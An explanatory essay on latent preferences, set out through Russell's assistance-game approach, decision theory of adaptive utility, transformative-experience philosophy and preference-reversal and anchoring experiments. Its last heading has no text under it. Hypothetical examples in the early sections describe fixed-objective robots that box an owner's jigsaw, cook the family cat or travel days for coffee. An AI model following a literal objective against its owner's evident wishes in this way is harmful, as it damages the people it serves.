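# Latent preferences: why people cannot tell a robot in advance everything they want

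## What a latent preference is

A latent preference is one that does not show in what a person says in advance. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied such preferences for decades, mostly under other names. These preferences now also matter to people who design robots and other machines that act on someone's behalf. Because people cannot write down everything they want before a machine starts work, it is not enough for the machine to obey instructions. Some designers have therefore turned to machines that infer what a person wants from what the person does.

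Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses the durian as an example. Some people think this fruit tastes better than any other in the world. Others compare it to sewage, stale vomit and used surgical swabs. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, deliberately avoided tasting one before the book came out, and so could not say which camp he belonged to. He had read plenty of descriptions, and reading more would not have helped. He suspects that many people are in the same position about a future career, a future spouse or what they will do when they retire. (The philosopher L. A. Paul had already used the same fruit to raise a problem for theories of rational choice, as Russell found out after writing the chapter.)

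Russell uses the word "preference" broadly. Suppose a person could watch two films, each showing a life she might go on to lead, in such detail that watching it was like living it. She has a preference in his sense if she could then say which life she would rather have, or that she did not mind. Nobody can run this test, but under this definition a person can have preferences about things she has never encountered, because it includes what she would choose as well as what she has chosen so far. A stimulus is the object, option or experience that brings out a latent preference, such as the first mouthful of durian. An explicit instruction is a command, goal or written objective that someone gives a machine before it acts.

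### Three ways for an instruction to fall short

Suppose a robot cooks and tidies for Ruth, who lives alone. She tells it to clear the living-room table, where she has been doing a jigsaw for two weeks. She does not want the robot to put the jigsaw back in its box, and would have said so at once if asked, but she did not think to mention it. This is an unstated preference, which the person knows, or would recognise immediately, but leaves out of the instruction.

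Russell gives a grimmer example. A domestic robot is looking after the children while their parent works late. The children are hungry, the refrigerator is empty, and the robot sees the cat. It has information about the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. No parent would think to tell a babysitter not to cook the cat, and unstated preferences are generally difficult for this reason. Any single omission is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but there are indefinitely many, and Ruth cannot tell beforehand which ones her robot will run into. Dorsa Sadigh, who works on human-robot interaction at Stanford, described the same problem with self-driving cars to Quanta Magazine in 2020. If you ask people in the street what they want such a car to do, they will say it should avoid collisions. Yet a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that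 its passengers feel sick, and Sadigh has been stuck in San Francisco behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag.

Now suppose Ruth has never eaten bitter melon, and the robot asks whether to put some in Thursday's curry. She can only guess. Whether she likes it is an undiscovered preference, one that her make-up has already settled but that she will not know until she tastes it. A longer instruction would not help, because Ruth doesn't know the answer either. A confident instruction may even mislead the robot. Russell imagines a woman so sure she dislikes durian that she always avoids it, until someone slips a little into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. The robot could also know more than its owner, for instance if it had detected a genetic predisposition to loathe the flavour. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, show that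 people who must learn their tastes by experience will never learn some of them, since trying a new thing means giving up a familiar one.

The remaining case is a constructed preference, which did not exist before the situation and which the situation forms, partly through the way it presents the options. For example, the robot has emptied a bookcase to dust it and offers to put the books back either by subject or by size. Ruth has never thought about how to arrange them. If the robot shows her a picture of each arrangement, she may choose size because it looks neater. If it asks which would let her find a book faster, she may choose subject. Neither answer has to be a mistake about what she wanted, because she may have had no preference before the robot asked.

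Psychologists have good evidence that people make up preferences on the spot. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with an exchange among three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to discuss preferences. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second that he calls them as they are, and the third that they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences, too, often don't exist until people are asked for them.

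His main evidence comes from gambling. He and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of their studies on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. A typical pair of bets looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

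Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Each player first chose between the two, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. The choices split about evenly, but players put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws people's attention to the sums of money, while choosing leads them to give more weight to the odds.

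A player with a settled ranking of the two bets should have given the same ranking whichever way the experimenters asked. Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect, with larger stakes and clearer instructions among other things, and mostly failed. Two teams eventually succeeded, in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Their results show that people can arrive at a stable ranking under pressure, but not that they had one beforehand.

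So an instruction about the bookcase fails for a different reason from one about the jigsaw or the melon. Ruth does not yet have a preference about the bookcase when she gives the instruction. The robot cannot simply ask her, as it could about the jigsaw, because the wording of the question partly determines her answer.

### Telling a discovery from a construction

It is hard to know whether someone has discovered an existing preference or formed a new one. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson was attracted to a pillow when he first encountered it, and offered this as a sign of a dormant preference. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, reply that something in the shop might have caused the attraction without his noticing. They still think dormant preferences are real. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already be disposed to like sweet things, and will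 then prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. But Kivetz and his colleagues doubt that anyone can currently test whether a particular choice came from such a disposition or from the surroundings.

They suggest treating most choices as a mixture, and cite a formula from Tversky and Simonson:

$$V(x,S) = v(x) + \theta\, g(x,S)$$

Here $x$ is an option and $S$ is the set of options on offer. The term $v(x)$ is the value the option has for the person regardless of the other options, and $g(x,S)$ is the value it gains or loses because of them. The number $\theta$ sets how much $g(x,S)$ counts. If $\theta$ is zero, the person is only finding out what she already liked. As $\theta$ grows, more of her preference comes from the situation. For example, Ruth might have a settled liking for bitter flavours but no settled preference between bitter melon and aubergine, in which case her preference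 between them would depend partly on the menu.

*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), another reply to Simonson, calls his notion of an inherent preference unclear. It adds that construction can affect how much people enjoy a thing, not only how much they expect to. If that is right, even a taste test does not measure an inherent preference alone, since Ruth might like the melon on a good evening but not on a bad one.

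This is awkward for Russell's example of the two films. He writes that there is a fact about which film a person would prefer, based on who she is now, just as there is a fact about whether she will like durian. But there might be no such fact if her verdict depended on which film she saw first. Russell could answer that the laboratory choices are too crude to count against him, since he holds that small choices are only indirect evidence of what people prefer. That answer seems only partly convincing for the casino bets, because the players had the complete odds and payoffs in front of them.

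A preference update and a preference change can look alike from outside. In a preference update, a person learns more about a preference they already had, as Ruth does when she tastes the melon. In a preference change, a person comes to want something different through a process other than learning about themselves. Russell's extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery. He thinks a useful household robot is bound to affect what its owner wants, which leaves the question of which effects should be allowed.

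### Reasons for being unsure

Russell separates two kinds of uncertainty about one's own preferences. He is unsure whether he would like durian. There is a fact to be found, but he cannot find it by thinking. He would have to eat some, or perhaps compare his DNA with that of people who love the fruit and people who hate it. He is also unsure which of two positions on a Go board he would rather have. He knows that he wants to win, but he cannot follow the consequences of each position far enough to see which is better for him. More computing power would resolve this second kind of uncertainty.

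The distinction matters for a robot because the two problems have different solutions. If Ruth cannot decide between two meal plans for the month, and cares only about cost, waste and not eating the same thing twice in a week, the robot can work out which plan suits her better without cooking anything. But it cannot calculate whether she likes bitter melon unless it has data about other people who resemble her.

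Often both kinds are present at once, and the options are also described too thinly for anyone to judge. Russell gives the example of Alice, a school-leaver whose careers counsellor offers her a choice between "librarian" and "coal miner". Alice may not know how she feels about coal dust compared with book dust, and she cannot work out how she would make the best of either career. She also does not know whether the local mine will still be open in twenty years, which is a doubt about the world rather than about herself. If she says "librarian", she reveals only a little. Russell concludes that it is a mistake to treat such choices as a person's preferences. The same is true of most of what Ruth tells her robot. "Something light for dinner" covers many dinners, including some she would not want.

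### Fixed objectives and Russell's alternative

Most work in artificial intelligence has followed what Russell calls the standard model, in which people build a machine that optimises, give it an objective, and let it run. The objective may be a goal with a penalty for each way of reaching it, in which case the machine looks for the route with the lowest penalty. Or it may be a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, in which case the machine looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total. Either way, the machine treats the objective as complete, so it gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out and has no reason to ask about it. If the reward function for Ruth's robot gives points for clear surfaces and none for jigsaws, the robot puts the jigsaw in the box, and shouting at it to stop would not change its calculation.

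Russell proposes to build machines on three principles instead. He means them as guidance for researchers and not as laws for the machine to look up:

1. The machine has one aim, which is to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

The second principle is the unusual one, but it has less effect than it may seem to without the third. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that if a machine can never learn any more about the objective, it may as well average over the possibilities and treat the average as fixed. Suppose the robot gives Ruth an even chance of liking bitter melon, and scores a melon curry at +6 if she likes it and −10 if she does not. The average is −2, so it never cooks one. If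 it can offer her a spoonful first, its uncertainty gives it a reason to find out, because it will then make the curry only if she likes it, and the average rises to +3, minus any trouble the spoonful causes her. Russell and his colleagues have turned the principles into a mathematical model called the assistance game, in which a machine must serve a person's reward function without knowing what it is.

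On this approach, explicit instructions are still useful as evidence of what a person wants. Russell imagines that Harriet has stopped at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot for coffee, but the station has none. A robot that took the order as its goal would travel to the nearest town, two hundred miles away, and return ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee. A better robot would infer from her words that she wants coffee and believes there is some nearby at a reasonable price. When it found that she was wrong, it would come back and tell her. She may only have needed something to wake her up, in which case a cola would do.

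How much a robot can learn from someone's behaviour without being told depends on the kind of latent preference. A robot that has watched Ruth step carefully round the jigsaw every evening has good grounds for leaving it alone. It has much less evidence about whether she likes bitter melon, because she has never had the chance to accept or refuse it, so the robot would have to offer her some. With the bookcase, the robot partly shapes her response by choosing which two arrangements to show her and how to show them.

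## Theories of choosing before you know what you like

Suppose Ruth and the robot are choosing a dessert, and neither knows whether she would like durian because she has never tasted it. Decision theory usually assumes that a person knows her own utility function, which scores outcomes as a reward function does for a machine. She picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average score weighted by probability. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot dropped the assumption. In their theory of adaptive utility, a person assigns probabilities to several utility functions, any of which may be hers. When she tries something, she compares how much she enjoyed it with how much she expected to, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the usual formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Russell cites their 1979 paper *Adaptive Utility* as the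 standard reference.

Russell describes a trick that makes uncertainty about your own tastes formally identical to uncertainty about the world, such as tomorrow's weather. It treats you as sure that you like likable things, but unsure which things are likable. "Likable by Ruth" then becomes an unknown property of the durian, much like its ripeness. Game theorists have used this device routinely since John Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley, published a series of papers on games with incomplete information in 1967 and 1968. Russell adds that it has given people an excuse to ignore uncertainty about preferences, because they can treat it as uncertainty about the world. The calculations give the same result either way, but a robot that needs to know whether Ruth would like the durian must still study her, because it can't learn this from the fruit alone.

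### Twenty desserts

Say Ruth gives durian a 0.3 chance of being worth +10 a serving to her, and a 0.7 chance of being worth −10. Her usual dessert is worth 2. For a single dessert, the expected utility of durian is

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times (-10) = -4$$

so she should have the usual. Now suppose she has 20 desserts ahead of her, and one serving is enough to show her whether she likes durian. If she does, she eats it all 20 times, for a total of 200. If she doesn't, she loses 10 on the first evening and goes back to her usual dessert for the other 19, which leaves her with 28.

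| Policy over 20 desserts | If she likes durian (0.3) | If she does not (0.7) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try it | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Try it once, then choose well | 200 | 28 | 79.6 |
| Have it every time | 200 | −200 | −80 |

Trying durian once is worth almost twice as much as never trying it, even though she will probably hate it. With these values, trying it is worthwhile if she has at least four desserts to come. Over 20 desserts, it is worthwhile as long as her chance of liking durian is above about 7%, so she should try it even if she is 90% sure she would hate it.

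Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early exploration as an investment in information. In Ruth's case, a serving on the first evening can improve nineteen later ones, but if she waits until only three desserts are left, the risk is no longer worth taking. This is one possible explanation for Delaney and colleagues' result that people leave some of their tastes undiscovered. For someone who has few desserts left, or who sees only a 5% chance of liking durian, it is sensible never to find out.

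A first taste may not be conclusive. Suppose that 60% of people who would come to love durian enjoy their first spoonful, compared with 10% of those who would come to hate it. If Ruth enjoys hers, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she will love durian from 30% to 72%. If she doesn't, the probability falls to 16%. That is still well above 7%, so if a full serving would settle the question, one unpleasant spoonful is not enough reason to give up. Experiments are needed to determine how much a real first taste reveals.

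### What a robot can learn from "never serve durian"

Suppose Ruth tells the robot never to serve durian. For a single dessert, she should refuse it whenever she thinks her chance of liking it is below 60%. If the robot knows the other numbers, it can infer that her estimate is below 60%, but not much else. She may have eaten durian and hated it, in which case the instruction is right for all 20 desserts. Or she may be guessing, with an estimate of 30%, and thinking only about tonight. She would use the same words in both cases, but in the second the instruction leaves her 39.6 worse off over the 20 desserts. She might also have a reason unrelated to taste, such as the smell in the refrigerator.

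The robot would learn more by asking whether she has ever eaten it. Russell thinks a tactful robot could be very helpful in alerting people to preferences that rest on supposition or fear of the unknown, but that is very different from secretly adding some to her fruit salad. The calculation includes only her enjoyment of desserts, and leaves out the value of being able to rely on the robot to do as she says.

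### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot even begin a calculation like Ruth's for many of life's largest decisions. Her best-known example is whether to have a child, and another is whether to become a vampire. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) describes two ways such an experience changes a person. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches her something she could learn only by having it, such as what it is like to see colour. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul thinks becoming a parent, joining the army or emigrating may too.

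*Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), a survey of the debate, sets out the argument from epistemic change. To choose rationally, a person must put a value on each outcome. In the personal decisions that interest Paul, much of that value lies in what the outcome would be like to live through. The person can judge this only by imagining herself in the outcome, and she can imagine it only if she has had an experience of that kind before. Someone who has never been a parent therefore cannot put a value on being one. Knowing the other consequences, such as the cost, is not enough, because the experience might be good or bad enough to outweigh them all.

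Paul allows exceptions. A person who simply wants an heir, or wants a new experience whatever it is like, can choose on that basis. Paul also says that trivial cases are easy, because someone curious about a new food can try it and move on if she doesn't like it. So Ruth's durian causes no trouble, even though tasting it is an epistemically transformative experience.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied to Paul in *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015). He points out that many decision theorists would not be persuaded by her argument, because they hold that only preferences are psychologically real and that utilities are a convenient way of representing them. On that view, a person can choose rationally without consulting any numbers. But these theorists cannot explain why a person prefers one thing to another, and most people do give reasons for their preferences. Pettigrew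 therefore accepts Paul's terms and treats her challenge as a problem for someone trying to reason her way to a decision.

His example is a bet on a coin. Heads wins him a slice of toast with Vegemite, which he has never eaten, and tails costs him £1. He does not know how much he would value the toast. So he divides each possible state of the world into finer ones, which also specify his own utilities. If $S$ is an original state (heads or tails) and $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the utility functions he might have, the new states have the form

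$$S \;\&\; \text{my utility function is } u_i$$

Within each of these states, he knows what the toast is worth to him, because the state specifies it. He then needs only a probability for each state, and he can collect evidence about that as he would about anything else, without knowing what Vegemite tastes like. This is the same approach as treating "likable by me" as an unknown fact. Russell remarks that neither Paul nor Pettigrew refers to Harsanyi or to Cyert and DeGroot.

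The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives a case from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa that supports this reply. Everyone who looks into a certain box has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It still seems rational to look.

### Trying durian and having a child

In a later paper Pettigrew puts numbers on the choice to adopt. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, imagines that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. A person who takes these proportions as her own chances, and is certain that her application would succeed, gets

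$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-12) = -0.8$$

She should apply if she values remaining childless at −2, but not if she values it at 0. She can calculate this without knowing what parenthood is like.

However, this calculation treats the choice as a one-off, like ordering a single dessert. Most of the value of trying durian came from Ruth's freedom to stop. If the adopter could also stop and return to her old life, valued at 0, she would remain a parent only in the cases worth 10 or 3. The expected value would rise from −0.8 to 2.8, minus any loss from a bad trial. But she cannot responsibly return a child, so the case for experimenting, which is strong for food, mostly disappears. She can still use Pettigrew's method to choose, but she has no easy way to find out whether she chose well.

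Paul grants that a person can list the possible utilities and attach a probability to each. Her main objection is that the probabilities are based on other people's reports. She thinks someone who decides about her own life this way is alienated from the decision, as if she had let "Big Data or Big Morality" decide for her. Pettigrew answers that a person who consults a survey is trying to find out about herself. Suppose 70% of respondents value being a parent highly, and she adopts 70% as the probability that she would too. If she then learned that the respondents differed drastically from her in everything else they valued, she would drop the figure, whereas someone merely following the majority would have no reason to.

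This seems right but incomplete, and Paul has since conceded part of it. She returned to authenticity in *Transformative Experience: Replies to Pettigrew, Barnes and Campbell* (2015), and her later position is clearest in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019). There she accepts that expert advice can supply the missing values, but objects that it does not supply understanding. If you tell a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he has an operation, he will still not know what green is like. Paul thinks this matters because the operation may make it harder for him to get around and may change his relationships. Knowing what he would gain would help him see why those drawbacks were worth accepting.

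The complaint has little force for durian, as Paul would agree, because nobody feels alienated from a dessert she ordered on a friend's recommendation. It has more force for the life choice, but it shows only that the person lacks something she would like to have, not that choosing on the best available estimate is irrational.

Sarah Moss defends Paul with a different worry, about which group of people the figures should come from. A person might take her 30% from parents in general, when the proportion is quite different among adoptive parents, or among parents with as much family support as she has. Moss argues that if she cannot rule out that one of those groups fits her better, her 30% is not knowledge and cannot give her a reason to act when the stakes are high. Pettigrew objects that the same argument would apply to a doctor who gives a seriously ill patient a treatment that worked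 in 98% of trial cases. If so, Moss has found a problem with statistical evidence in general that isn't specific to transformative experience. The same doubt applies to Ruth's 0.3, since the figure for people in general may be too low for her if she grew up on strong cheese and fermented fish.

Critics have also questioned whether imagination is as weak as Paul supposes. Someone who has never seen a yellow grape can make a reasonable guess from red and green ones, and someone who helped raise a much younger sister has some idea of parenthood. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than those about familiar ones. This weakens the claim that transformative choices are a special case, though people may predict both badly.

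### When the experience changes the person

Pettigrew's method of listing possible utilities works if Ruth's taste does not change while she learns what it is. A personally transformative experience changes the utilities themselves, so it causes a preference change as well as a preference update. Paul's most striking example is the frontal lobotomy. If everyone who has had one seems content afterwards, experts can predict that you would be content too, but this is no reason to have one, because the operation itself produces the approval. Likewise, vampires' enthusiasm for being vampires is evidence of what you would think after the bite, but you may not care now what such a creature would enjoy.

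Pettigrew's proposal is to give a person's past, present and future selves each a say. At any moment $t_j$ she has a local utility function $lu_{t_j}$, which measures how much she values things then. To evaluate an outcome, she takes the local utilities that all her selves in that outcome would assign to it, and adds them up with weights:

$$u = \sum_{j} \beta_{t_j}\, lu_{t_j}(A \,\&\, S)$$

Here $A$ is the act, $S$ is the state of the world, and $\beta_{t_j}$ is the weight she gives to her self at time $t_j$.

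Suppose a woman now assigns a value of 6 to a life of evenings with friends and 2 to a life with children. If she adopts a child, she will come to value life with children at 9. For simplicity, the example counts only two selves, the present one with weight $w$ and the future one with weight $1-w$. Adopting is worth $2w + 9(1-w)$. Not adopting is worth 6, because her values then stay as they are. She should adopt if and only if $w$ is less than 3/7, or about 0.43.

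So the answer depends on how much weight each self gets, and decision theory does not determine that. Pettigrew considers giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one. That would let a left-wing voter discount the views of the right-wing person she might become. But it would also let the woman turn down adoption merely because parents value different things from her, and Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong if she does. Appealing to what she wants to value doesn't help, since that may change too. She is now glad to put friends above family, but as a parent she would be glad to put family first.

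Pettigrew developed the idea further in a 2019 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul made two objections to it in 2022. One is that it treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she has to balance, when the difficulty was to see them as herself. The other is that it assumes the selves' utilities can be measured on a single scale. In the example, the parent's 9 and the woman's current 6 have to be in the same units of value. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but whether any such method succeeds is an open question. His reply therefore deals well with not knowing what you like, but it does less for someone whose likes will change, because she can follow his method exactly and still not know what weights to use.

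Paul's own solution is that people can choose a transformative experience for the sake of discovery. On this view, a rational person becomes a parent to find out who she will become, or declines because she prefers to remain who she is. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. Critics ask why the unknown character of parenthood cannot outweigh the value of discovery if it can outweigh every other consideration. The proposal also does not help someone choose between two transformative options, since both offer discovery.

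### Goals that come from acting

The organisation theorist James March was less sure than the theorists discussed so far that a person could, even in principle, know or at least estimate her preferences before she acts. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), he argued that a rational choice involves two guesses, one about what will happen and one about how the person will feel about it when it does. Theorists had worked hard on the first guess and neglected the second.

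Adaptive utility handles that neglected guess well, but March went further and proposed that people form some of their goals by acting and then making sense of what they have done. Suppose Ruth goes to a pottery class because a friend has a spare place, and by spring she wants a kiln. She had not thought of this goal before the class, so it would be odd to say that she had wanted a kiln all along, or that in September she should have put a probability on wanting one. Someone who insisted on settling her goals before acting would miss those that come only from acting. March concluded that vague and changing goals are not always a defect for a decision theorist to remove.

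This advice is harder to apply than Cyert and DeGroot's theory because it offers no way to calculate how much to experiment. It also makes failure difficult to recognise, since Ruth could have called it a discovery even if she had come to dislike pottery. A robot can use a trial of durian to find out whether someone likes it, but the class may produce a preference that no earlier observation of Ruth could have revealed.

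### Choices that knowledge does not settle

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some choices stay hard even when the chooser has all the facts, including those about her own tastes. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) reconstructs the argument. A woman has sampled an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, cares only about which is tastier, and finds that neither is. If they were equally tasty, adding whipped cream to the pie, which she agrees improves it, should make her prefer the pie. But she may still find that it is no better than the sorbet. In that case, the plain pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang describes the two as "on a par".

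No utility function can represent this. If the pie and the sorbet each have a number, either one number is larger or the two are equal, and if they are equal, any improvement to the pie puts it ahead. One objection is that the woman has exact utilities but can't read them precisely enough to notice the cream. Chang answers that a person has authority over how things taste to her, so once she has tried both, she has nothing left to find out. That is plausible for a dessert, but it rules out by assumption the possibility that people know their own tastes only roughly.

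Chang holds that when the reasons on each side have run out, a person can create a new one by committing herself to some feature of an option. Her commitment then becomes a reason for choosing that option. If parenthood and childlessness are on a par for someone, there is no hidden number for her to find, but she can make herself a person for whom one of those lives is right. This comes close to Paul's later claim that such a choice is about whom you want to be, but it does not depend on ignorance. It also gives a more dignified account of some constructed preferences. If Ruth decides to be someone who keeps her books by subject, she has done something different from picking the arrangement that looked better in the robot's picture.

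Goodman argues that machines that learn a reward function from people's choices will misinterpret some of them. If the woman takes the pie, the machine will infer that she finds it at least as good as the sorbet, but she doesn't. The machine also can't easily tell in advance which choices are like this, since small choices can be hard and large ones easy. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. This seems too pessimistic for desserts, because a robot could record that both are acceptable and let her pick. The point is more serious for choices about a career or having a child, because a machine that decided by prediction would take away the person's chance to settle the choice by committing to an option.

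Durian is probably not a case of this kind. If one serving is worth +10 or −10 to Ruth, she can find out which by tasting it, without any commitment. But theorists cannot work out by reasoning alone how many preferences are like that. The 0.3 and the 10 in Ruth's calculation are invented. If one in three of the people who have never tried durian would love it, a robot that never suggested it would deprive its owners of a lot of enjoyment. If only one in fifty would, they would do better on average never to try it. The arithmetic shows that it can be rational to try something you expect to dislike, but to find out how often people have undiscovered preferences, researchers have to give them things they have never had.

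## Experiments on whether preferences exist before exposure

Researchers cannot directly observe whether Ruth already has a preference about a food she has never eaten, so they can only ask about it in different ways and compare her answers. If the preference exists before the question, her answers should agree, apart from random error. If she forms it while answering, they should shift with the wording, the order of the questions or a number she happens to have in mind. Since about 1970, psychologists and economists have run many such experiments, though more often with gambles, noises and imaginary job offers than with new foods.

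### Choosing and pricing

The casino players who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot showed what psychologists call a preference reversal. Slovic and Lichtenstein had expected it, because in their 1968 study people's prices had depended more on the sums of money than their choices had. Slovic attributes this to poor adjustment. Someone pricing a bet she likes starts from the most she could win and lowers that figure to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough.

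Someone whose prices for two bets contradict her choice between them can lose money without playing either. Suppose a player prices a safe bet at 8 chips and a long shot at 12, but prefers the safe bet. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, trade her the safe bet for it, and buy the safe bet back for 8. She has then lost 4 chips and holds no bet, and the experimenter can start again. Some of the people Lichtenstein and Slovic tested still stuck to their answers.

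In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals. One of their thirteen objections was that people might behave oddly around psychologists, so they had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals remained. Another sceptic, Reilly, put the cash on each player's desk and got fewer reversals, but still a substantial number. Letting people trade the bets in a market was not enough to stop the reversals either; that took repeated rounds and heavy penalties as well.

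In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out where the inconsistency comes from. Call the safe bet $H$, the long shot $L$, and the prices a player puts on them $C_H$ and $C_L$. If each price is worth exactly as much to her as the bet, a reversal implies

$$C_H \sim H \succ L \sim C_L > C_H$$

where $\sim$ means "as good as" and $\succ$ means "better than". The chain starts and ends with the same sum of money, which would have to be better than itself. So either her preferences really do run in a circle, or her prices do not match what the bets are worth to her when she chooses. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The rest came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, and by far the commonest mistake was to price the long shot so high that the player would rather have had the cash.

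People may focus on the prizes when pricing a bet because prices and prizes are both sums of money. When the researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's pass to every cinema in town, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. They also found reversals without any gambling. Offered $1,600 in eighteen months or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

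These results don't show that people have no preferences, since at least half of the answers in a typical experiment were consistent. The players were also weighing odds against sums of money, and a person can be bad at that but still have a settled liking for a food such as durian.

### Judging options together and apart

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that preferences can also reverse when the form of the answer stays the same, depending on whether people see the options side by side or one at a time. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment by Hsee, Loewenstein and two colleagues about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People judged the first candidate more favourably when they considered the two separately, but preferred the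 second when they compared them.

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge in isolation. Most voters don't know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for one district, but they know what they think of drink-driving. Once they see both job figures, they can tell that one is five times the other.

The prices people would pay for different quantities of ordinary goods show a similar pattern. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for smaller and larger amounts of toilet paper, apple sauce and tuna. The amount affected the price 2.5 times as much when the same person valued both amounts as when different people each valued one. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them.

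This is weaker evidence that people construct their preferences than the gambles are. Someone may have always wanted more jobs for her district but not known that 1,000 was a small number. She would then have had a preference but lacked the information to apply it, whereas the gamblers were not missing information like this.

### Arbitrary prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for a product. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. A random draw decided which answer counted, and each student could actually end up buying one item. The fifth of students with the highest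 numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one.

Psychologists call such a number an anchor. A student might not know what keyboards cost, so for their other experiments the researchers chose something with no shop price, a loud, high-pitched noise. Everyone heard a sample before pricing it. In the first of these experiments, the researchers asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. A computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had asked for less heard the noise and received the computer's price. Under this rule people do best to answer honestly,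 because asking for more can only lose them a deal they would have liked.

| What people valued | People | After a low anchor | After a high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 60 seconds of noise | 132 | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| 100 to 600 seconds of noise | 90 | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 30 seconds of noise, in an auction | 53 | 38 cents | $1.32 |
| Noise they would bear to avoid a vinegar drink | 59 | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

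In the first noise experiment, people named nine prices, and the gap between the groups persisted. But people in each group asked for more money for longer noises, and their prices rose in similar proportions whatever their anchor had been. An economist who saw only one group might have concluded that these students knew exactly what a minute of noise was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. A person's first price is partly arbitrary, and she then keeps her later prices consistent with it.

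The order of the questions had a similar effect. People who had just priced a 100-second noise wanted $5.56 to listen to a 300-second one, while people who had just priced a 600-second noise wanted $3.65. In another experiment, everyone saw three anchors, either rising from 10 to 90 cents or falling from 90 to 10. Those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents to listen to the last noise, and those who began with 90 asked for 63. If people had treated the anchors as information, the order should not have mattered once they had seen all three.

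In the auction, six to eight people each wrote down how much they wanted to be paid to hear the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within each group converged over nine rounds, but the gap between low-anchor and high-anchor groups persisted. Low-anchor groups earned an average of 8 cents per noise, and high-anchor groups earned 59 cents. People in a group can therefore come to agree on a value by following each other, without any of them having discovered it.

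The anchors did not affect every judgement about the noise. After the experiment with the longest noises, 90 students ranked 300 seconds of noise among eleven annoyances that included missing a bus by a few seconds, buying spoiled milk and having a blood test. The noise came second on average, and the anchor made no detectable difference to its rank. In another experiment, 44 students chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed painfully in a vice. Of those who had started with a low anchor, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of those who had started with a high one. In a group that small, the difference amounts to about two people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The ranking is better evidence, and it suggests that the students knew how unpleasant the noise was compared with other unpleasant things but not how to express that in cents.

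The problem also arises without money. The vinegar experiment involved no payments, and people had just sampled both the noise and the drink. Those asked to choose between the drink and three minutes of noise would put up with roughly twice as much noise as those asked about one minute. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three more studies in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If that is right, the construction of preferences can affect whether people like something at all, as well as how much they value it.

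### Attempts to repeat the anchoring results

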